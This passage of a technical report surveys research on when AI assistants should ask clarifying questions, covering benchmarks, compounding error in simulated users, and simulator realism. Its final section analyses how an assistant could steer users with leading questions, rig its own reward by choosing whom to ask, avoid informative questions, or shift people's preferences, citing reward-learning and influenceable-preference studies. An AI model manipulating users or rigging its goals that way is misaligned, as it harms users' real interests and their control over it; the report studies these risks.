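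### Two questions instead of ten

The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of preferences that the result satisfies. All the methods in this table used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the two figures in each cell are for users whose profiles were available in advance and for new users:

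| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5%, 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1%, 42.9% | 9.8, 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1%, 50.8% | 22.2, 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5%, 49.5% | 2.0, 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8%, 56.0% | 2.1, 2.0 |

With examples of people's preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about one fifth as many questions. The figure for new users is fairer because, for the other group, the examples included the profile of the person REVOIR was serving.

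These REVOIR results depend on how the assistant tracks preferences as well as on its rule for deciding when to ask. They come from a version that tracks the probability of each preference separately. Another version used the same rule but tracked complete sets of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36%, about the same as ReAct. An assistant can't judge the value of a question well if it has a poor estimate of what the user might want.

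Because REVOIR looks only one reply ahead, it can miss two questions that are useful only together. Suppose replies in the editing example are 60% reliable. One reply never changes the edit, so its value is zero. But after two independent replies of "a trim", the probability that the user wants a trim is 0.77 and the trim is worth 7.7. Two such replies occur 28% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth 0.2 points, yet an assistant that looks one reply ahead would never ask the first. Tang and colleagues found a similar case in planning shared rides. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to a planner that uses only the written records, but it changes the best plan once the planner takes the day's other restrictions into account.

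### Looking further ahead

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that plans up to three questions ahead without training the model. A language model proposes questions, sorts the remaining possibilities by whether each implies a yes or a no, and repeats this for each branch. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain over the whole tree. With GPT-4 and a known list of possible answers, this raised the success rate from 50.5% to 71.2% on one version of the game 20 Questions, and from 43.7% to 67.3% on troubleshooting problems.

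Information gain works well in 20 Questions because every wrong guess is equally bad. In medicine, a question that separates two illnesses with the same treatment may provide as much information as one that detects an emergency. The method also ignores the burden of asking and assumes that every answer completely rules out some possibilities. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, since a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. When the method looks ahead, it averages over the possible follow-up questions instead of assuming that it will ask the best one, so it undervalues questions that prepare for a good follow-up.

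### Training models to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) builds information gain into training. Its method, CIGAsk, rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. If someone asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering two years, "Which period are you asking about?" gets a large reward, while "Could you provide more context?" gets little. A question about spelling would get none, because the reward measures information about the answer, not about the user in general.

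Log-probability is an imperfect measure of a reply's usefulness. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2% scores the same as one that raises it from 50% to 100%, but the first will rarely change what the assistant says.

The information reward also didn't teach the model when to ask. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus for asking about ambiguous queries and a penalty for not asking about them or for asking about clear ones. On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries with the bonus and penalty, compared with 17% without them. It also asked for clarification on 26% of clear queries. Because just 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were about clear queries. The method requires people to label which training queries are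 ambiguous, and the penalty for an unnecessary question is the same whatever is at stake.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to ask questions on behalf of agents that use software tools. The model's reward is the change in the log-probability of the user's full goal. Across five agents, success rose by 3.7% on average, with 0.3 extra steps. The simulated user had to be strict during training, because if it had revealed the goal in reply to any question, vague questions would have been rewarded too. The reward counts every detail of the goal, including those that don't affect what the agent does next.

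The two groups disagree about which model should measure the gain. Deng and colleagues use the model being trained, so that the reward reflects its own beliefs. When Li and colleagues tried this, their F1 score for answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.80 to 0.61, which they attribute to the reward shifting as the model learns. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the choice harmed Deng and colleagues' results.

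Facts that are easy to obtain aren't always the ones that lead to a good answer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, add lookahead to the training reward. They removed information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. A question earns points for each missing fact it recovers immediately and for how well the final answers in simulated continuations cover all the facts, minus a penalty for each further turn. Removing the lookahead part lowered coverage from 0.67 to 0.60 on the vaguest requests, although the model recovered almost as many facts per question.

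The researchers measured how often different versions of one 27-billion-parameter model asked a question:

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained with lookahead | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Uncertainty of Thoughts asked questions about complete requests almost as often as about vague ones, plausibly because its score counts what a question might reveal but not the drawbacks of asking it. Only the trained model clearly distinguished the two kinds of request.

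None of the seven untrained models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including three leading commercial ones, asked about more than 11% of the vague requests. This doesn't prove that they should have asked about the rest. The benchmark treats a question as the right response to every request with missing information, even if a sensible default would have satisfied most users or a mistake would have been easy to correct. It also gives every missing fact equal weight.

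### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

Tang and colleagues use 43 planning tasks to measure whether models' questions uncover the facts that matter. The person holding the missing facts might know that one vehicle has to return by 10:00 and another by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, which an optimisation program can check exactly. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

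The benchmark measures a fact's importance by the worst case, not the average. It takes the plan that does best in the worst case and calculates how much that plan could lose if the planner doesn't know whether the fact is true. By this measure, an assistant that doesn't know which edit the user wants loses 30% of the best result, because the moderate cut is worth 7 out of 10 either way. The loss would still be 30% if 99% of users wanted a trim, but perfect information would then be worth only 0.1 points, and the assistant should simply make the trim. A fact that the benchmark counts as important may therefore be too unlikely to be worth asking about.

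The study also shows that relying on corrections is risky. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An assistant that expects every correction to include the fact it needs will act too early.

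## How does uncertainty about replies build up over a conversation?

To look several exchanges ahead, an assistant has to predict the user's second reply from a first reply that is also a prediction. As the conversation gets longer, possible transcripts multiply and errors in the predicted probabilities accumulate. If the assistant is also wrong about θ, the same mistake affects every turn. Each real reply can reduce this uncertainty by giving the assistant evidence about θ.

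### Counting transcripts

Suppose the user might give any of four replies at each turn, and the assistant chooses its messages by a fixed rule. There are then 4 possible transcripts after one turn, 16 after two, 1,024 after five and about a million after ten.

This growth makes exact calculation slow, though many of the 1,024 transcripts may end in the same edit. The assistant needs only the average value over transcripts, which it can estimate from a sample. In the editing example, suppose it asks which edit the user wants and follows a reply that is right nine times in ten. The user gets 9 if the reply is right and −1 if it is wrong, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the average is then 0.3 for 100 simulated conversations and 0.1 for 900. It depends on the sample size and how much the outcomes vary, not on how many transcripts are possible.

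If the reply model is wrong, simulating more conversations only gives a more precise estimate of what that model predicts.

### A small error at every turn

The *overlap* of two probability distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Their *total variation distance* is one minus the overlap. If 70% of users would answer "a trim" and 30% "one page", and the model predicts 75% and 25%, the overlap is 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 and the distance is 0.05.

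Assume that this distance is at most ε at every turn, for every θ and every earlier transcript. Write P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the model's. The assistant's own messages have the same probabilities under both, so only the replies matter, and the probability of a transcript τ followed by a reply u is P(τ) · P(u | τ). The smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors, so

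Σ_τ Σ_u min{P(τ) · P(u | τ), P̂(τ) · P̂(u | τ)}
≥ Σ_τ min{P(τ), P̂(τ)} · Σ_u min{P(u | τ), P̂(u | τ)}
≥ (1 − ε) · Σ_τ min{P(τ), P̂(τ)}.

Each turn therefore preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap. The overlap starts at 1, so after T turns the two distributions over transcripts differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.05 and T = 10, the limit is 0.40. Lobel and Parr use this argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) to improve a 2002 result about how errors in a model affect the values it predicts. The usual proof adds ε at every step, which gives 0.5 after ten turns and 2 after forty, although two distributions can differ by at most 1. The product gives 0.87 after forty turns.

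The limit can't be lower without further assumptions. Suppose a user never leaves, but the model predicts a 5% chance at each turn that they close the window for good. By the tenth turn, the model predicts a 40% chance that the conversation has already ended.

A limit on the error in expected utility follows directly. The overlapping part of the two distributions contributes the same value to both averages. The rest has a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, and at worst it is worth the maximum under one distribution and the minimum under the other. If outcomes span a range of width D, the two expected utilities differ by at most

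D · [1 − (1 − ε)^T],

which is 4 points for D = 10 in the case above. This also holds after averaging over θ, provided the assistant's starting belief about θ is right.

The error is smaller if the value builds up over the conversation, because the model still predicts the early turns well. When each turn is worth between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr show that the error in the total is at most T − [1 − (1 − ε)^T]/ε, or about 2 points out of 10.

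When the assistant chooses a plan, it may overestimate the value of the one it picks and underestimate the best one, so it can lose up to twice the larger of the two errors. The optimiser's curse also makes it more likely to overestimate the plan it picks.

These are worst cases, and many errors in a reply model are harmless. If the model predicts "one page, please" and the user writes "a single page pls", the assistant should make the same edit. Errors matter only in the parts of a reply that affect the assistant's next message or the outcome.

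*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when learned models go badly wrong over many steps, the cause is probably that the one-step error was never small in the sense the theory requires, not that small errors accumulated. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites compounding error as the reason some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

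*CTE-Bench* (2026) measured this growth directly for language models that predict the responses of software rather than people. Each model had to build on its own earlier predictions, and in the median scenario it made its first mistake at the second or third response. After ten responses, at most 9.8% of scenarios were still exactly right, which is what a constant error rate of about 21% per response would produce. Requiring exact matches is fair for software but too strict for people, who can say the same thing in many ways.

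### Errors that repeat

Some errors have a common cause. If the assistant wrongly believes that a user likes long explanations, it will overestimate the value of its messages at every turn.

Suppose the error at each turn has a standard deviation of 1. Over ten turns, independent errors partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. If all ten errors are the same, the total has a standard deviation of 10. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total over T turns is T + T(T − 1)ρ. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation over ten turns from 3.2 to 4.4.

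A reply model can give accurate probabilities for each single reply and still be wrong about a whole conversation. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Under the second, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both beliefs give a 1/3 chance of tails on any one toss, but the chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second. A user with a fixed preference is more like the second coin, because the same preference affects all their replies.

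The difference affects decisions. In another of their examples, a service recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. Each type is almost certain to enjoy one of the first two films and dislike the other, so each of these films has a 50% chance of pleasing the user. The other two each have an average chance of 62%. A service that looks at one film at a time picks the second pair, which leaves a more than 10% chance that the user enjoys neither film. The first pair almost guarantees that the user enjoys one. An assistant that can send two drafts faces a similar choice, and should consider sending a trim and a summary instead of two moderate cuts.

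Developers should therefore test a reply model on whole sequences of replies. Wen and colleagues proved that if the KL divergence between a sequence's true and predicted distributions is d, a decision based on the prediction loses at most √(2d), for rewards between 0 and 1. Tests on single predictions can miss errors in how a model predicts sequences. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), clear differences between methods appeared only when the methods had to make ten predictions jointly.

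The same issue affects methods that calculate uncertainty step by step. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives an equation that adds the uncertainty at each step to the expected uncertainty at the next. The equation is exact if the agent's uncertainty about each situation is independent of its uncertainty about the others, and no situation occurs twice. Conversations don't meet the first condition, because replies at turns three and eight, for example, both depend on θ. The equation could then treat errors that add up as if they cancelled out.

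When an assistant simulates a conversation, it should also keep one θ for the whole run, or update its belief on the simulated replies before drawing again, as AssistanceZero in effect does. If it drew a new θ from its starting belief at every turn, its simulated user might ask for a trim, then a summary, then a trim again, and long conversations would seem much more predictable in total than they are. Luis and colleagues use both kinds of sampling with their ensemble, generating some simulated runs from a single member and others by picking a new member at every step.

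### What real replies correct

The spread of 10 is a forecast from before the user says anything. Suppose each reply names the right edit 80% of the time, independently of the others. The assistant's chance of guessing the right edit starts at 60% and rises to 80% after one real reply, 90% after three, and 94% after five. Simulated replies can't raise this chance, because the beliefs they lead to average out to the assistant's starting belief.

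Real replies also remove past prediction errors. Once seven of the ten turns have happened, the assistant knows what the user said in them and has to predict only three more. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the error falls from 0.40 to 0.14.

More replies may not correct a mistake about what replies mean, though. Suppose the assistant believes that replies are 95% reliable when they are really 70% reliable. After two replies of "a trim", it is 99.8% sure that the user wants a trim, when it should be 89% sure. Asking again may not help either, because a user who misunderstood the question once will probably misunderstand it again. The figures in the previous paragraphs are based on the assumption that errors in different replies are independent.

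The user may also change their mind. If there is a 10% chance at each turn that the user switches from one edit to the other, an assistant that is 95% sure which edit the user wants should be only 86% sure by the next turn, unless new evidence arrives. An assistant that treats θ as fixed will keep relying on old replies.

### Do assistants use what users tell them?

Language models often make poor use of later messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One maths problem began, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user later revealed how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many Jay needs and how fast they melt.

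Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged about 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse when the instruction came in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. They tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it. In this report's terms, they acted on a point estimate of θ and failed to update it.

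The simulated users were more helpful than real ones, since they always supplied everything needed in the end. The researchers therefore expect the drop to be larger in practice. On the other hand, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later work suggests that the problem is partly fixable:

- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models fail to work out what the user means but are able to do the tasks. Their method for closing that gap substantially reduced the drop.
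- *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap for incomplete requests, using the model's own answers to complete requests as the only examples of good answers.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents. Most were still less accurate and less reliable over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Some systems found the right evidence and then failed to use it in later turns.

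Models have more trouble when users change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users revised details or switched to a different request partway through. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with the single-turn version, even for models that did very well on a single turn. On software tasks, several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls.

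An assistant that relies on becoming more certain as the user talks has to check that it does. Otherwise it may ask a useful question, get a clear answer and still make the edit it had planned from the start.

### Planning again after every reply

An assistant can earn more by choosing again after each reply than by committing in advance to the most likely conversation. In the editing example where replies are right nine times in ten, the most likely answer to "A light trim, or one page?" is "a trim", with a probability of 58%. An assistant that asked and then made the trim whatever the user said would earn 6 − 1 = 5 on average, compared with 8 for one that waits for the answer and chooses again.

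Planning a response to every possible reply in advance would also earn 8, if the assistant could list all the replies and assign them the right probabilities. But users say things the assistant wouldn't have listed, such as "it's for the board, and they stop after the first page". An assistant that plans again after each reply can use that information. It also commits only to its next message, so its forecast of later turns only has to be good enough to rank the messages it could send now.

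*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that has five turns to work out which of 300 products or films a user wants. At each turn, a language model proposes questions, each with a few answer options, and the assistant can also name an item instead of asking. *Monte Carlo tree search* then chooses among these moves by simulating conversations one at a time from the current belief about what the user wants. Each result updates the estimated value of every message in that simulated conversation.

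To pick a message, the search uses the score

V + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

V is the message's average result so far, N is how many times the search has reached this point, n is how many times it has tried this message here, and c is a constant. P increases with a question's expected information gain. The search gives the highest scores to messages that have done well or that it has rarely tried, so it does little work on unpromising branches.

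The program ran only 50 simulations per turn. With five possible messages and four replies to each, a complete tree for five turns would contain 3.2 million conversations. Each simulation takes little compute, because the simulated reply comes from looking up an item's attributes instead of running another language model. After the real reply arrives, the program removes the items that the reply rules out, updates its belief and plans again.

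The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered, using a 4-billion-parameter model on four datasets:

| How the program chooses a message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 51–57% |
| Highest information gain, one step ahead | 65–77% |
| Tree search without information gain | 73–82% |
| Tree search with information gain | 82–90% |

Looking several steps ahead helped more than information gain alone, and combining the two worked best. The right item rose steadily in the program's ranking over the first three turns. But the "user" in these tests was another language model that was given the target item and answered questions about its attributes. The planner assumed much the same kind of user, so the results don't show how well it would work with people who misremember, change their minds or ignore the options. REVOIR also plans again after each reply, but it looks only one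 answer ahead, so it depends less on forecasts of what the user will say.

### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

Language models that play users are the most common reply models for assistants, and they are noticeably unlike real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, with the same assistant. Their index measures similarity to people from 0 to 100 by averaging six comparisons: the user's style, how much information the user gives, how the user clarifies things, how the user reacts to errors, how often the assistant succeeds, and how the user rates the assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

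The simulators were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator more human in some ways, but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

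The people in this study were also playing a role, so their behaviour may differ from that of customers with their own money at stake. The index doesn't measure errors in probabilities, so it doesn't give a value for ε. But other studies found the same kind of difference. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributed 62.2% of failed conversations to the user when the user was a person, and 40.0% when it was a simulator. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users reveal more than real users and are more easily satisfied.

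These differences could distort an assistant's plans in opposite directions. Simulated users who explain everything in their first message make questions look unnecessary, while those who always answer clearly make questions look more useful than they are. The net effect depends on the task, so developers can't correct the distortion just by raising or lowering the penalty for asking.

A simulator imitates users better when it has more information about them. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on maths problems or documents, then measured how well ratings from simulated conversations matched ratings from real users. Adding a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences or style raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. In maths, it also cut the simulated user's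 average message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people.

However, the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to imitate. An assistant talking to a new user has no such profile and needs to find out those details, among other things. The correlations also measure how well simulators rank assistants, which is easier than predicting what a person will say next.

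*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared instructing a simulator with retraining it. A language model told to act as someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Given one simulated and one real message, a classifier would score the simulated one as more artificial 88% of the time. That is possible only if the two distributions of messages differ by at least 0.51. With ε at 0.51, the upper bound on the error reaches 97% after five turns, so it guarantees almost nothing.

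Only part of that difference is wording. Telling the model to write short messages didn't make its searches realistic. On one set of questions, real users' searches found nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those turns, the unmodified simulator's searches still found a relevant passage 57% of the time, which hid most of the failures. After the researchers retrained a small model on real messages, that 57% fell to 14%, and the classifier could no longer tell the model's messages from real ones.

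Three people tried to pick out the real user in 30 pairs of dialogues. They were right 28 to 30 times against the original simulator and 4 to 11 times against the retrained one. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so someone who got only 4 right probably noticed a difference and misread it. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead conclude that people can't tell the retrained simulator from a real user. The test should also be repeated with messages from ordinary users, because the benchmark's organisers wrote the "real" ones.

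Retraining doesn't always work. The four specially trained simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The assistant succeeded less often with these simulators than with people, but the researchers think this was because the simulators had trouble following instructions for complex roles, not because they were more realistic. A newer simulator, UserLM-2.0, stays on task better. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 4.3% of its turns do nothing to advance the user's goal, compared with 6.9% for people and 19% to 51% for most other retrained simulators. UserLM-2.0 still uses many more words than people do.

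### Simulated users who forget what they want

The limit 1 − (1 − ε)^T assumes that predictions are no worse late in a conversation than early on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that language models stray from an assigned role as a conversation continues, in one study within eight rounds. A likely reason is that the instructions at the start influence the model less as more text follows them.

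*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) found that an ordinary simulator failed 137 times in 500 long tasks. In half the errors, it skipped a step, gave up on its first choice too early or did things in the wrong order. A new method reduced these errors by 85.5% and the number of failed tasks to 34.

For an assistant planning ahead, a simulated user whose goal changes during the conversation is worse than an occasional odd reply. If the user starts out wanting a summary and later acts as though they want a trim, the assistant scores the outcome with a θ that no longer explains the replies. In the simulation, early answers then look like weak evidence about what the user will want at the end, even if real users are consistent.

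Telling the simulator in advance how the conversation should go causes a different distortion. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), simulators with instructions for the whole conversation wrote highly detailed requests about 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for real users. The simulators put requirements into the opening message that people would have mentioned later or not at all.

### Trusting replies too much

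Suppose the assistant has learned from cooperative simulated users to expect 95% of answers to its question to be right, but only 70% of real users' answers are. It expects asking to be worth 10 × 0.95 − 1 = 8.5, so it asks. Its average return is actually 10 × 0.70 − 1 = 6, which is less than the 7 it could have had by making the moderate cut immediately.

The reply model is off by 0.25 for both kinds of user and utilities span 10 points, so by the limit derived earlier, the plan's expected utility can be off by at most 2.5, which is exactly the gap between 8.5 and 6. The user loses only 1 point because the alternative wasn't much better.

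Too little trust is also costly:

| Believed reliability | True reliability | Choice | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Ask | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 70% | Ask | 8.5 | 6 |
| 70% | 95% | Moderate cut | 7 | 7 |
| 70% | 70% | Moderate cut | 7 | 7 |

In the third row, the assistant underestimates its users and loses 1.5 points, more than the overconfident assistant loses in the second row. An error loses no points here if the estimated and true reliability are on the same side of the 80% break-even point. For example, an assistant that estimates replies to be 95% reliable when the true figure is 85% still makes the right choice, although the results will be worse than it predicted.

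The assistant can treat the reliability of replies as another unknown. If reliabilities of 95% and 70% seem equally likely, the average is 82.5% and asking is worth 7.25, so the assistant should ask. Suppose the user answers, the assistant follows the answer, and the user says that the edit is wrong. This outcome is six times as likely if replies are 70% reliable as if they are 95% reliable. The probability that replies are 95% reliable falls from 50% to 14%, and the average reliability falls to about 74%, so the assistant should make the moderate cut without asking on the next similar request.

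This correction matters more if the assistant uses one reply model for everyone. Over ten users, the overconfident assistant expects a total of 85 points but gets 60 on average, and the shortfall grows with more users. The assistant can learn about the problem only from users who say an edit was wrong. If users fix the report themselves or leave, the assistant will keep asking.

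## Does planning over replies lead the agent to steer people or defer to them?

An assistant that can predict replies can also choose messages based on the replies they will get. Instead of asking "A light trim, or one page?", it could write "I'll just give it a light trim, OK?" More users would agree to a trim, including some who wanted a one-page summary.

Suppose half of the users who would have answered "one page" to the neutral question go along with the leading one:

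| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that favour a trim | 58% | 79% |
| Probability of wanting a trim after such a reply | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Probability of wanting a summary after the other reply | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Value, with 1 point subtracted for asking | 8 | 6.5 |

The leading question is worth less than the 7 earned by making the moderate cut without asking. Leading the user makes agreement more common but weaker as evidence. The two effects cancel, so the assistant's average belief stays at 0.79 × 0.72 + 0.21 × 0.14 = 0.60. Because later beliefs always average to the current one, the assistant can't plan to become convinced that the user wants a trim.

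This leading question also can't be more useful than the neutral one in any other task, if both take the same effort to answer. An assistant that asked the neutral question could reproduce the leading question's replies by tossing a coin after each "one page" and counting heads as agreement. The coin toss discards information, which never improves a decision on average. Some loaded wordings do reveal more, since a user who rejects a strong suggestion probably means it, but the assistant would then choose them because they are informative.

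All of this assumes that the user's actual preferences θ determine the score, that the reply model is correct, and that nothing the assistant says changes θ. The assistant can gain from steering the user if any of these assumptions fails.

### When the user's final words set the score

Suppose summaries are harder to write well, so that one is worth only 9 even to a user who wants it. An assistant scored by whether its edit suits the preference the user *states* would average 8.6 with the neutral question and 8.8 with the leading one, so it would ask the leading question. Scored by what users actually want, it would average 7.6 with the neutral question and 6.3 with the leading one.

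Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already discussed agents that select the values they will come to have. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, give two tests for whether an agent is learning its reward function or choosing it. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal and earns 10, while medicine earns 1. What the child knows about its parents makes all the difference:

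- The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child picks its goal by picking whom to ask, so the process is *riggable*.
- The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Either parent's answer reveals a fact that was settled beforehand, and the process is *uninfluenceable*.
- Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is *unriggable*, because asking either parent gives the same 50% chance of each goal. But the child still influences the result, since its choice of parent determines its goal whenever the two disagree.

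Formally, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. It is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) · R,

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point in the history onwards. It is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the possible environments. History then matters only as evidence about the environment, and the environment determines the reward. An assistant that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed θ meets this stronger condition. One that adopts the user's last statement as its goal generally doesn't.

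A riggable process can make an agent do worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way.

Unriggability alone still doesn't stop an agent from changing its goals to make reward easier to get. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" each still have a 50% chance of being the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing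 on purpose is easier than winning.

They also trained simple agents on a grid version of the career example. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, it gave each career half the weight in its goal, so heading straight for the banker's money scored 4.9. Under the reward function both parents would have named, the same behavior scored −0.1. An assistant scored on stated preferences could have the same reason not to ask a question whose answer would make its job harder.

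Their remedy is to define the goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in an envelope can write the reward itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched it on. For the editing assistant, the goal could be whatever the user would have answered to a neutral question. But nobody observes that answer once the assistant has asked something else, so the assistant needs a good reply model to estimate it.

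### When the assistant misreads agreement

An assistant can have the right goal and still steer people if it misinterprets their replies. Suppose one part of it predicts replies and another interprets them, as the separate heads of AssistanceZero do. The first part correctly predicts that 79% of users will agree to the leading question, but the second treats their agreement as if it were an answer to the neutral one. The assistant then expects its average belief in a trim to rise from 0.60 to 0.77. It values the leading question at 8.2 and the neutral one at 8, so it asks the leading question, which actually earns 6.5.

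Developers can test for this fault by averaging the assistant's later beliefs over the replies it predicts and checking that the result equals its current belief. A drift in one direction means the two parts contradict each other.

The test won't find an error that the assistant makes both when predicting replies and when interpreting them. If it treated replies to the two questions the same way in both steps, there would be no drift, but it would still choose the leading question if saying "OK" took users slightly less effort.

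Simulated users are a likely source of such errors. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studied personalised models with real and simulated users, found that models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. In conversations with people, sycophancy from either the person or the model tended to increase the other's. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, however, the model became less so on its next turn. An assistant that learned from simulations would therefore be poor at predicting how its flattery affects real conversations.

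### When the conversation changes what people want

People's preferences also change, sometimes because of what an assistant tells them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting θ change from step to step in response to the system's actions.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates this at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates it at +100 each time. If a system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. A system that judges everything by his final preferences would convert him even if it had only one step.

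Scoring by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive. But if Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would persuade him to believe them again if he later changed his mind. Satisfying initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that scored by this ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him from quitting.

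Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases and found a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the system can do little or nothing. One cautious objective requires the system's behavior to be at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

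We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Bob's ratings could just as well describe a child who dislikes piano lessons and is later glad of them. A mild version of this problem arises when the editing assistant shows a user a good one-page summary and the user decides that short reports are better after all. That seems helpful, but the assistant would cause the same kind of change in θ if it talked the user out of wanting a summary because trims are easier.

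Planning further ahead has mixed effects. It gives slow forms of influence time to work, as in Bob's case, but it can also reveal delayed harm. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may predict that showing clickbait would lose the user's trust.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems that know a user well could gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them. A more accurate posterior over θ doesn't prevent this, and could make the persuasion more effective.

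### Models trained on user feedback

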